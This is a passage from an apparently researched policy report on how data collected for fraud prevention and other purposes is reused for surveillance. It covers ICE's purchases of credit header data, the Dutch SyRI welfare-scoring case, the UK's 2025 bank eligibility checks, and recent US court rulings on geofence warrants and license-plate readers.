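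The proposal might have done less to stop ICE than its supporters hoped. According to Wu (2025), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, the 1970 law already lets a bureau give a government agency a person's name, current and past addresses, and employers, even if the agency has none of the purposes listed in the law. ICE could therefore still have asked a bureau for an address. It would have lost easy access to headers' Social Security numbers, birth dates and phone numbers, which can be used to link a person's records across databases. Wu urged the CFPB not to add a broader exemption for government buyers, warning of searches that include people nobody suspects.

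The CFPB, by then under the Trump administration, withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025. It said in *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025) that the proposal did not match its current reading of the law and that commenters had questioned its authority to issue the rule. Any new attempt would require a new proposal.

### Would tighter rules help identity thieves?

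The Consumer Data Industry Association (2025), the credit bureaus' trade group, told the CFPB that fraud detection depends on comparing many people's records, including wrong ones. In *Sales of Personal Data on Consumer Credit Reports Draw Scrutiny*, Vittorio and Weinberger report an example from LexisNexis in which a scammer uses one stolen Social Security number on ten credit applications with ten different addresses. The mismatched addresses reveal the fraud. The association argued that a law requiring the company to use only verified data would force it to discard the records that exposed the scammer.

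The association offered two figures, each from an unnamed member company. One company estimated that fraud models lose 32 percent of their predictive value when they use only data that complies with the 1970 law. The other found that companies could confirm the identity of 99 percent of consumers opening accounts if they used header data, but only 86 percent if they did not. Without header data, another 130 of every 1,000 applicants would have to prove their identity another way, such as with a driver's license. The people who could not be confirmed were disproportionately young, Black, Asian or Hispanic.

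The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures the effect of removing header data from account opening, where the CFPB would have allowed it. The 32 percent estimate is more relevant because the proposal would have applied the older law's accuracy rules to fraud models. But the association's letter did not explain how the member had calculated it, and a loss of predictive value does not measure how many more thefts would succeed.

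Online shops are the industry's strongest example. Preventing fraud in an ordinary retail sale is not a listed purpose under the 1970 law, so retailers would have lost the data. Andrew Smith, a former Federal Trade Commission official who had represented LexisNexis, doubted that the CFPB had the power to add an exemption for retailers. If he was right, Congress would have to write one.

Wu replies that fraud checks and consumer rights can coexist. She cites a man who could not open a bank account because a reporting company had wrongly listed him as dead. The company argued that the listing was header information, which would prevent him from using the 1970 law to correct it. If people cannot correct errors in fraud data, fraud checks may shut out honest customers as well as thieves.

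*Unbridled and Underregulated* (Kraczon and Sherman, 2025), a report from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that the GLBA relies on long notices that few people can read and gives people no way to refuse exempt sharing. The report urges regulators to revive the CFPB's proposal. When EPIC condemned the proposal's withdrawal, it also argued that data brokers themselves enable scams. Selling personal details more freely may help banks recognize thieves, but it may also help thieves impersonate their victims. Neither side has measured the net effect.

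Congress could avoid much of this dispute with a narrower rule that lets companies use header data against fraud, including in shops, but requires a court order before a broker sells it to the government. The industry could still object to this rule by citing its example of investigating violent crimes without waiting for a warrant, but not by citing its fraud figures.

### ICE's purchases in 2026

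ICE has bought more data since the proposal failed. In September 2026 it awarded Thomson Reuters a $125 million contract for data and analytics, according to *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026). The award was contested, and it followed a contract from six years earlier that had become a building block of the Department of Homeland Security's surveillance, according to *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026).

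Cox (2026) reported in August, in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, that ICE also planned to pay LexisNexis millions of dollars for data to feed into a system run by Palantir. An agent who looks up one person already has a name and a reason to search, but software that receives a steady feed could sort through many people's records and suggest whom to look for, especially if ICE combines the feed with the tax and health records that federal agencies have begun to pool.

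### How banks analyze typing and swiping

Banks also collect fraud data that customers don't knowingly provide. Behavioral biometrics measures how a person uses a device. Software in a banking app or website can record how long someone holds each key, the time between keystrokes, the speed and curve of a swipe, and the angle of the phone. It may also record whether they paste in details that most people know by heart.

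To compare a session with the customer's earlier ones, a simple version of the software turns each measurement *x* into a *z*-score:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the customer's usual value and *σ* is the standard deviation, or how much that value normally varies. Suppose a customer usually leaves 180 milliseconds between keystrokes, with a standard deviation of 20. A session with gaps of 240 milliseconds gives a *z* of 3. If the swipe speed gives 1 and the phone's tilt gives −2, the software can square the three values and average them to get (9 + 1 + 4) / 3, or about 4.7. The customer's own sessions would average about 1, so this session looks suspicious.

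Commercial systems generally use many more measurements and learn how to weigh them from past fraud. They also consider facts about the payment, such as its size and whether the recipient is new. The bank allows payments with low scores, asks for another proof of identity when the score is middling, and blocks the payment or calls the customer when it is high. A broken wrist or a new phone can raise an honest customer's score, so there is good reason not to block payments based on typing alone.

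Comparing customers with their own profiles is verification. A bank or vendor that compares a session with stored profiles of known fraudsters is doing identification, and the same technique could in principle recognize an ordinary person across websites.

### Fraud exemptions in state privacy laws

Few state rules would prevent this sharing. According to Kraczon and Sherman, every general state privacy law exempts either the companies or the data that the GLBA covers. If a state exempts the company, its law doesn't apply to anything a bank does, including measuring typing. If it exempts only the data, the law still applies to any information the GLBA doesn't cover.

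Many of these laws also exempt fraud prevention by companies that are not banks. The table gives three examples.

| Law | Financial exemption | Fraud exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's consumer privacy law | Financial institutions and data under the GLBA | Does not restrict a company's ability to prevent or detect fraud, if the processing is necessary and proportionate |
| California's consumer privacy law | Data under the GLBA | A company may refuse to delete data that it reasonably needs for security, including against fraud |
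| Washington's 2017 biometric law | Financial institutions under the GLBA | Does not count fraud prevention as a commercial purpose, so its notice and consent rules do not apply |

Colorado, Connecticut and Texas use wording similar to Virginia's, and Illinois's stricter biometric law also exempts financial institutions. California explicitly counts keystroke patterns as biometric information if they can identify someone, so an online shop there has duties that a bank may not have.

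Virginia's version usefully bars a company that relies on the fraud exemption from using the data for purposes the law does not allow. A shop could measure typing to stop thieves but could not use the exemption to justify advertising. However, the law also allows companies to cooperate with police over suspected illegal conduct, so data collected to prevent fraud could end up in other investigations.

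The reuse of credit headers beyond fraud prevention is well documented in the utility records and ICE's contracts. Similar reuse of behavioral biometrics still seems to be only a fear, since there is no comparable public case of a bank or vendor passing typing or swiping profiles to immigration agents. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because Equifax sold utility headers for years before the utilities found out. But behavioral data is also less useful to ICE. An agent can use an address to find someone, while a typing profile helps only if the agent can compare it with typing from another site or device.

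## What happens when governments pool data to catch fraud?

Banks look for fraud partly by comparing customers with their own past behavior, while welfare agencies more often compare different offices' records on the same person. If a woman tells the benefits office that she lives alone, but the tax office lists a partner at her address, one record is probably wrong and she may be receiving too much money. To find such mismatches, a government has to combine data that people gave to several offices for different purposes.

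### From linked records to an investigation

An agency first links the records, usually through an identity number or a combination of name, date of birth and address. A mistake at this stage, such as merging two people with the same name, can look like fraud. Software then checks each linked record against a list of risk indicators, which are circumstances that the agency associates with fraud, and adds up points:

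*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

Each *x* is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if not, and each *w* is the number of points the indicator carries. The agency looks more closely at anyone whose total, *S*, reaches a cut-off.

Suppose an undeclared bank account is worth six points, registering several vehicles in a short time is worth four, and renting several garages is worth two. If the cut-off is eight, someone with the bank account and the garages is investigated, while someone with the vehicles and the garages scores six and is not. Whoever sets the points and the cut-off decides who becomes a suspect. People who don't know the indicators cannot explain in advance that, for example, the garages belong to a brother's business.

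The cases an agency finds also depend on where it looks. Suppose that in each of two districts, 5 percent of households receive money they aren't entitled to. Inspectors visit 400 households in one district and 40 in the other, and find 20 cases and 2. A model that learned from the number of cases would rate the first district ten times as risky, although their rates are the same. Visiting a random sample of households in both would reveal the error.

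### SyRI in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to score people for possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The Hague District Court (2020) traced the practice to 2003, when several agencies agreed to run joint anti-fraud teams. A 2005 project used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticized this, investigators moved the data linking into an environment they called the "black box" and used it until 2010. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis only in 2014. Danish lawmakers similarly approved the registration of burglars' DNA after police were already relying on it.

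The law listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could link, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, past fines, integration courses for immigrants, and whether a person had health insurance. Municipalities, the tax authority, the benefits agencies, the labor inspectorate and the immigration service could form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. Police and prosecutors could not request a project or supply data, but they could ask for the resulting reports if they needed them for their work.

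A foundation that handled data for the municipalities replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with codes and ran the risk model. It then decoded the records the model flagged and sent them to analysts at the labor inspectorate. If the analysts agreed that a case deserved investigation, the minister issued a "risk report", which the agencies could use for up to two years. The government did not notify the people concerned, who could learn of a report only by asking.

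Of the 21 projects the agencies completed with SyRI or its predecessors between 2008 and 2014, 19 targeted a particular neighborhood. Later projects covered the Afrikaander district, Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam; Schalkwijk in Haarlem; and parts of Capelle aan den IJssel. At the hearing, the government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

### Why the court stopped it

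Civil liberties groups sued in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right must be necessary and proportionate to its aim.

The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, and it did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked. It also found the law's statement of purpose specific enough, so a challenge based only on that statement would have failed.

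The government lost mainly because outsiders could not check the system. It kept the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret. Its lawyers described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not verify that or see how the inspectorate had validated the indicators. Analysts reviewed the software's results, but the public could not see how they made their selection either.

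The judges considered SyRI's stated purpose together with the amount of data and found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for the system. Each agency decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members represented agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

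The claimants also argued that SyRI stigmatized poor neighborhoods. The court found a risk that the model would make biased links based on income or immigrant background, and it could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The finding is narrower than many summaries of the case suggest, but it puts the burden on the government to show how its model works.

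Under the judgment, SyRI's legal basis no longer bound the groups that sued or the people they represented. The court refused to order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data. Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that Rotterdam and other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 and that the government did not appeal.

### Did later Dutch law restore SyRI?

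The court struck down the scoring system but left Section 64 of the same act in force. That section lets agencies form alliances and exchange data to fight fraud, so they could still pool records after the ruling.

In June 2024, the Dutch Senate approved a broader law on data partnerships, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". It gives four existing partnerships a legal basis for combining and jointly analyzing personal data. The partnerships deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organized crime, and people whose problems involve both crime and care. The data protection authority had urged the Senate to reject the bill.

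This law restores some of what the court took away by letting agencies search pooled records for patterns again, but it does not revive SyRI's sweeps for welfare fraud in whole neighborhoods. Lawmakers also responded to the judgment by requiring the partnerships to explain their indicators to the public. A committee must advise each partnership on whether its work is lawful, but advice alone is a weak check. The Hague judges had already faulted SyRI's steering group for having no power to bind the minister.

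### Bank checks under the UK's 2025 Act

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 became law on December 2, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Banks and EMIs face detailed new information and account direct deduction obligations*. It lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, send banks an "eligibility verification notice". The bank must search its customers' accounts and report those that may show an incorrect payment.

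DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) explains that the bank looks for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit, or Employment and Support Allowance. The government does not give the bank a list of claimants. The bank checks these accounts and the holder's other personal accounts, including savings and investments, against criteria in the notice. For Universal Credit, the usual example is savings above £16,000, the level at which a claimant loses the benefit. Which?, a consumer organization, gives the example of a Pension Credit recipient who appears to have been abroad for more than four weeks.

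Suppose a Universal Credit claimant has £9,000 in a current account and £8,000 in savings at the same bank. The £17,000 total is above the £16,000 limit, so the bank reports the account numbers, the holder's name and date of birth, and that the accounts passed the limit. It may also have to report the date this happened. It must not send statements, transactions or sensitive data, such as health or religious information. If the claimant kept the £8,000 at another bank, the check would miss the case because neither bank would see a total above the limit.

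The checks also reach people who claim no benefits. If a daughter manages her father's benefits and the money is paid into her own account, her bank may report her savings. The same can happen to a landlord who receives a tenant's housing money in a personal account, or to a partner who shares the claimant's account. DWP says it will not use such data once it finds them irrelevant and will destroy them, but it has to receive the data before it can judge that.

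### How the British checks can grow

Adding a benefit to the list requires regulations approved by both Houses of Parliament. According to Civil Service World's *Spring Statement*, other benefits could be added this way, but not the state pension. Regulations can also add new kinds of financial institution.

DWP can make other changes without a vote. It chooses the criteria in each notice, and its code says it may lower the savings figure to anywhere between £6,000 and £16,000, the range in which savings reduce Universal Credit without ending it. With a lower figure, banks would report many more accounts, including those of people who have declared their savings correctly. The department can also use a result to reassess a benefit that isn't on the list. If a bank's report leads it to stop someone's Pension Credit, it may tell the local council, which can then review that person's Housing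 Benefit.

These expansions stay close to the original purpose because they all concern whether someone is receiving the right amount of money. The Act also blocks one way the data could be used for another purpose, since a bank employee who suspects money laundering solely through complying with a notice does not commit an offense by failing to report it.

Officials must record why each notice is necessary and proportionate, and a senior civil servant must approve it. No judge or outside body has to approve it in advance, and the lack of such a check was one of the Hague court's complaints about SyRI. DWP staff must make any decision that affects a claim, and must weigh the bank's report with the department's other information before suspending a payment. An independent reviewer must report to Parliament each year on whether DWP followed the rules and whether the checks found incorrect payments.

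The Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, argued in *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill* (2025) that the measure puts low-income families under surveillance simply because they receive benefits. It also warned that wrongful investigations could leave families destitute if the Department for Work and Pensions suspended their payments. For example, a claimant could be wrongly investigated over a compensation payment that doesn't count toward the £16,000 limit. The duty to consider existing information protects claimants whose compensation is already on file, but it does less for those who never thought to report it.

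The British checks are easier to defend than SyRI in one respect, because they test facts that matter under published eligibility rules, such as the amount of someone's savings, while SyRI added up secret indicators. But according to Which?, the government does not publish the full list of criteria. In a written answer of November 2, 2026, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister confirmed that DWP had issued the first notice but would not name the bank, the benefit or the date, saying that details could help fraudsters adapt. That is a fair reason to hide an exact threshold for a while, but a weaker reason to hide which benefit a notice covers.

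*Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) reported that Chancellor John Healey had abandoned a separate plan in November 2026 to let officials see the savings of people trying to claim Universal Credit. That plan probably concerned new applicants. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) reported that DWP was still testing the Act's checks on existing claims before a wider rollout.

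### The American order on "information silos"

In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It told federal agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records as far as the law allowed, and to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money.

An executive order cannot override a statute. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent, but it exempts a "routine use", meaning an announced use that is compatible with the reason for collecting the data. An agency can propose a new use by publishing a notice, and the dispute is then about whether that use is compatible. Tax and food-aid data have stricter confidentiality rules.

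Immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses of shared data. The table follows four sources.

| Data | Original purpose | New use | Legal basis the government claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax addresses | Collecting taxes | Locating people sought by ICE | Exception to tax secrecy for criminal investigations unrelated to tax |
| Medicaid records | Running health coverage for people with low incomes | Locating people for deportation | Immigration law that entitles the authorities to federal records on foreigners' identity and location |
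| Food-aid records (SNAP) | Deciding who qualifies for food aid | A national database open to other kinds of enforcement | Federal power to inspect state program records, and the executive order |
| Citizenship checks (SAVE) | Checking immigrants' eligibility for benefits | Bulk checks of citizens as well, including registered voters | Duty to answer official inquiries about citizenship, and routine use |

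### What the courts blocked

In November 2025, in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the policy under which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had sent taxpayers' addresses to ICE. Tax law requires an agency to supply the taxpayer's address when it asks for information under the exception, and the IRS had answered requests that did not meet this condition. In a different lawsuit in February 2026, an appeals court in Washington declined to block the underlying agreement, so the government could still argue that properly completed requests were lawful.

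In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria barred ICE from using Medicaid data from the states that had sued, because the agencies had reversed a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation. Once they supplied one, he allowed them in December to share basic details, such as addresses and dates of birth, of people in the country unlawfully. He kept the block on health information and on the records of citizens and permanent residents.

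Food-aid data had firmer protection. The program's governing law lets states disclose applicants' information only for limited purposes, mostly related to running and enforcing the program. In October 2025 Judge Maxine Chesney ruled that the Department of Agriculture's plans for the data probably went beyond those purposes. She barred the department from withholding money from the states that had sued because they refused to hand over the data. The order did not protect other states, many of which had already handed theirs over.

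The Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE to Social Security records, which let states check people in bulk by Social Security number. In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan doubted that the changes were lawful but declined to suspend them during the lawsuit, because the challengers had not shown that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

These were all preliminary rulings, issued between August 2025 and February 2026, and later decisions may have changed them. The courts based them on statutes and administrative procedure, not on the constitutional limits on searches.

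### What the savings figures measure

The most specific forecast comes from the British government, which expects the bank checks to save £1.2 billion over five years, or about £240 million a year. Benefit overpayments cost £9.5 billion in 2024–25, according to DWP, so the checks would recover about 2.5 percent of this each year. Asked how much of the saving would come from stopping fraud, the department said in another answer published by UK Parliament that it could not separate fraud from mistakes by claimants or its own officials. Correcting an official's mistake is worthwhile, but it does not justify calling the measure a crackdown on fraud.

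Any such figure also depends on what would have happened without the checks. Suppose banks' reports lead DWP to stop £300 million in overpayments in a year, but staff would have found £80 million of that anyway and the extra work costs £30 million. The gain would be £190 million. During its test period, DWP could estimate how much staff would have found anyway by setting aside a random share of the banks' reports and recording how many of those overpayments its ordinary checks found. It would have to correct the claims afterward so that people did not build up debts because of the experiment.

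The Dutch government gave the Hague court estimates of total fraud, including €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, but these did not measure how much SyRI recovered. The claimants said SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful, and the court did not need to settle the point.

American claims have the same weakness on a larger scale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. The estimate covers losses across all federal programs, not the amount agencies would recover by sharing data. Sending a Medicaid patient's address to ICE recovers no money unless the patient was receiving benefits improperly. Sharing tax addresses could cost the government money, because immigrants who fear deportation have a reason to stop filing returns.

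## What limits have American courts set?

The courts that ruled on pooled federal data did not base their decisions on the Fourth Amendment, the main constitutional limit on surveillance in the United States. The amendment protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". To apply it, a judge decides whether police carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable.

Under the Fourth Amendment test from *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 wiretapping case, police conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime usually requires a warrant. To get one, police must show a magistrate probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence, and describe precisely what they want to search. If a practice is not a search, police need neither a warrant nor a reason, and the Fourth Amendment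 does not limit a surveillance system to the purpose for which a city bought it.

### Safety checks and ordinary crime control

Courts allow some searches and stops of people who are not under suspicion, such as airport screening and sobriety checkpoints, if the search or stop serves a special need like safety. This doctrine works much like a security exemption, and two Supreme Court rulings limit the purposes that qualify.

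*City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) concerned police roadblocks meant to catch drug offenders. Officers checked each driver's license, looked for signs of impairment and walked a drug-sniffing dog around the car. In 1998 they stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, 55 of them for drug crimes. The Court ruled 6–3 against the city because the program's main purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. The Court had upheld similar sobriety checkpoints in 1990, but their purpose was to get drunk drivers off the road. The Court added that police could almost certainly set up a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

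*Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) concerned a public hospital in South Carolina that tested some pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to police. Ten women sued after police arrested them. The hospital said it wanted to protect mothers and babies by pushing women into treatment. The Court, again 6–3, accepted that this might be the ultimate goal but found that the immediate purpose was to produce evidence for police, who had helped to design and run the program. The hospital therefore could not use a special need to justify testing patients without a warrant or their consent.

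Under these rulings, a checkpoint program loses its exemption if its main purpose changes from catching drunk drivers to finding drugs. This is the closest American constitutional law comes to purpose limitation, but the rule has gaps. In *Edmond*, the Court left open whether police could run a lawful sobriety checkpoint with a secondary purpose of searching for drugs. In *Ferguson*, it noted that hospital staff may have a duty to report evidence of crime that they come across during routine treatment.

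The special needs doctrine also applies only to searches and seizures. If looking up a car's past movements counted as a search, a city could hardly use the doctrine to justify doing it without suspicion, because catching car thieves and murderers is ordinary crime control. Most courts have found that these lookups are not searches, so the purpose of the cameras has not mattered.

### From a radio beeper to *Carpenter*

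In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police hid a radio beeper in a container and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. It added that "dragnet type law enforcement practices" might call for different principles.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) tested that reservation. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. One phone company supplied 127 days of records, averaging 101 locations a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records is a search. It reasoned that police could never have followed everyone in this way before phones, and that the records let them trace the past movements of a person they had not suspected when the phone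 company logged the data. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search, and it said that it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras.

The government had also relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court had applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. The Court declined to extend the doctrine to phone locations, reasoning that people can hardly live without a phone and do not meaningfully choose to share their movements.

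A federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to cameras in 2021. Baltimore's police had hired a company to fly planes that photographed about 90 percent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People appeared only as blurred dots, but police could follow a dot from a crime scene and use other evidence to identify the person. The company kept the images for 45 days. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, a closely divided court held that looking through them without a warrant was a search. By then the city had ended the flights, which had produced mixed results.

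### What *Chatrie* decided

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, which involved a much shorter period. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. Google held this information because hundreds of millions of users had turned on Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 meters.

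Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during one hour. Police picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including outside that radius. They then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. He pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the evidence on appeal.

The Court held 6–3 that police had carried out a search. The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as one. Justice Elena Kagan replied that even one trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that police were choosing their two hours from a record of everything. The Court also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, reasoning that using ordinary phone services is not the same as sharing one's movements with the police. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor,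 Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but reasoned that the records were Chatrie's own property. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

The case also shows how police can come to use data that a company collected for another purpose. Google kept Location History to improve its apps and to show people where they had been. It received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

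The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled it invalid because police chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a magistrate. Police had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Chatrie himself may gain nothing from the ruling, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a University of North Carolina analysis, predicts that this exception will apply. Google now stores Location History on users' own devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But other apps still collect locations, and the ruling has already affected other kinds of warrants. In August a federal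 judge in Mississippi cited it in ruling against warrants for data on every phone that had connected to a cell tower.

The law firm Paul, Weiss expects disputes over police requests for companies to search their records for everyone who typed a certain phrase or whose face resembles a photograph. Before *Chatrie*, Colorado's highest court had required a warrant for searches by phrase, but Pennsylvania's had not.

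### Norfolk's cameras

*Chatrie* did not concern license-plate readers, and judges disagree about how far its reasoning extends to them. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), decided five months before *Chatrie*, Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled against two drivers who had sued over the city's Flock cameras.

Norfolk had 176 license plate cameras in 75 clusters across 66 square miles, and kept most records for 21 days. During a test period of four and a half months, the cameras photographed one driver about 475 times and the other about 325 times. The system read their full plates two or three times a day on average. On days with more than one reading, the sightings were typically a few miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Both drivers were among the 5 percent whose plates the system read most often.

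Davis concluded that these records did not reveal all of a person's movements. Phone companies had logged Timothy Carpenter's location 30 to 50 times as often, and Norfolk's cameras usually could not show where a trip began or ended. Davis compared the city's view to looking at Baltimore's aerial photographs through a black sheet with 75 holes. The drivers argued that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell videos. Davis answered that the more police work it takes to reconstruct someone's movements, the less the cameras themselves can be said to track that person.

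In *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, written for the advocacy group Secure Justice, Parsi criticizes Davis for treating stored photographs as harmless until someone analyzes them. Parsi argues that the harm begins when the state gains the ability to trace people, because officials can later share the data or use it for something else. This is a fair description of function creep, but it only partly answers Davis, who also considered what police could learn by searching the database and still found it too little.

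His ruling on who may sue creates another obstacle. The two drivers could challenge the photographing, which happened to them every day, but not searches of the database, because police had never looked up their cars and seemed unlikely to do so. Most of the new uses of plate readers are such searches, and a driver cannot easily challenge an undisclosed search. Criminal defendants are better placed to do so, since prosecutors may have to reveal how police found them.

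Davis wrote that plate-reader surveillance could become unconstitutional as the cameras multiply, but that in Norfolk the answer was "not today". Other judges had taken a similar view. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 robbery case, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" before ruling for the government. The Norfolk drivers, represented by the Institute for Justice, have appealed.

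### The split after *Chatrie*

In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy near Tulsa, Oklahoma, noticed a car with a California plate and looked up the plate in Flock's national database. He found about 50 sightings in several states over the previous month. He stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, questioned her about her travels and searched her car, where he found a large amount of methamphetamine. The deputy had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the lookup, but Reason magazine reports that he had not yet seen a violation.

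On October 1 Judge Sara Hill ruled in *United States v. Kyle* that looking up the car's history was an unconstitutional search, and she threw out the drug evidence. As Smalley (2026) reported in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, Hill accepted that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's, but she objected that police could passively record people's whereabouts for a long time and use the records "for any purpose whenever convenient". She also rejected the argument that drivers are visible to everyone, noting that people carrying phones are often visible too.

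The next day, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit over San Jose's plate readers. The suit relied on the state constitution, so its dismissal offers little guidance on how judges should read *Chatrie*.

The Alabama ruling in November conflicts with *Kyle* more directly. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex cited Hill's decision in asking Judge Bill Lewis to exclude evidence from a Flock search. Lewis refused, relying on the *Knotts* rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). He wrote that Flock provides only "a snapshot" of a car when it passes a camera, and that judges should not speculate about what the network may later become.

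| Ruling in 2026 | What the person challenged | Records at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Schmidt*, Virginia, January | Routine collection of plate data | 75 sites in one city, 21 days, two or three sightings a day | No search |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma, October | Police search of a car's history | Several states, one month, about 50 sightings | Search; evidence excluded |
| San Jose, California, October | The city's network, under the state constitution | Plate data from the city's network | Lawsuit dismissed |
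| Alabama, November | Police search of a database | "A small amount of information", in Lewis's words | No search |

### Do the facts explain the split?

The number of sightings does not explain why Davis and Hill disagreed. At two or three sightings a day, Norfolk would have held 42 to 63 records of each driver at any time, about as many as the 50 sightings of Kyle that the deputy found from one month. Kyle was sighted fewer than two times a day on average.

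The length of time does not explain it either, since Norfolk kept records for three weeks and the deputy saw about a month of them. Virginia's Court of Appeals had also ruled for the government in a case about Norfolk's cameras from when the city kept data for 30 days. Camera density does not explain it, because sightings scattered over several states leave larger gaps than those in Norfolk. If judges were only measuring how closely the cameras followed a car, Kyle would have had the weaker case.

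The geographic range of the records may have helped her. A record of trips between states shows long journeys that one city's cameras would miss, and this one came from a network that few drivers can avoid. The deputy also looked up her car, whereas Norfolk's police never looked up the two drivers' cars. But police queried the database in the Alabama case too, and Lewis still found no search.

The deputy's lack of suspicion may have made Kyle's case more sympathetic. In principle, suspicion should matter only to whether a search was reasonable, because an act that is a search of an innocent driver is also a search of a suspect. Sanders's account does not give the number of cameras or sightings in the Alabama case, so a difference in the data could still explain part of the disagreement between Hill and Lewis.

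The split seems to come mostly from how the judges read the Supreme Court. Davis and Lewis emphasized how much a record reveals and whether the movements were on public roads. Hill emphasized that police had a searchable record of nearly everyone and could go back through it whenever they liked. *Chatrie* supports Hill on this point, because the Court refused to set a minimum amount of data below which police are free to look. But *Chatrie* also helps Lewis, because the Court stressed that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, and it distinguished *Knotts* partly on the ground that the case concerned public roads.

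Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, argues in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* that judges have only two coherent choices. They can hold that querying plate records from public roads is always a search under the amendment, or that it never is. He says a rule based on the number of cameras would invite police to stay just under the limit. Counting the cameras would also be hard. Norfolk's police own 176 and can see data from 43 that belong to others, so under a limit of 200, the city would pass if judges counted only its own cameras but fail if they counted all 219.

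A warrant rule would limit function creep, because police would have to show a magistrate evidence of a particular crime. Checks on where schoolchildren live would usually fail that test, as would searches for activists who aren't suspected of a crime. Police could still use the cameras to investigate any crime with enough evidence, including minor ones. Except in emergencies, though, they would lose some of the speed that makes the archive useful.

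No appeals court has yet settled the matter. *Kyle* does not bind other judges, and Flock expects higher courts to overturn it. Besides the Norfolk appeal, a federal appeals court in Chicago was due to consider Illinois's plate readers (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate reader cameras*).

### Private cameras, purchased data and reuse

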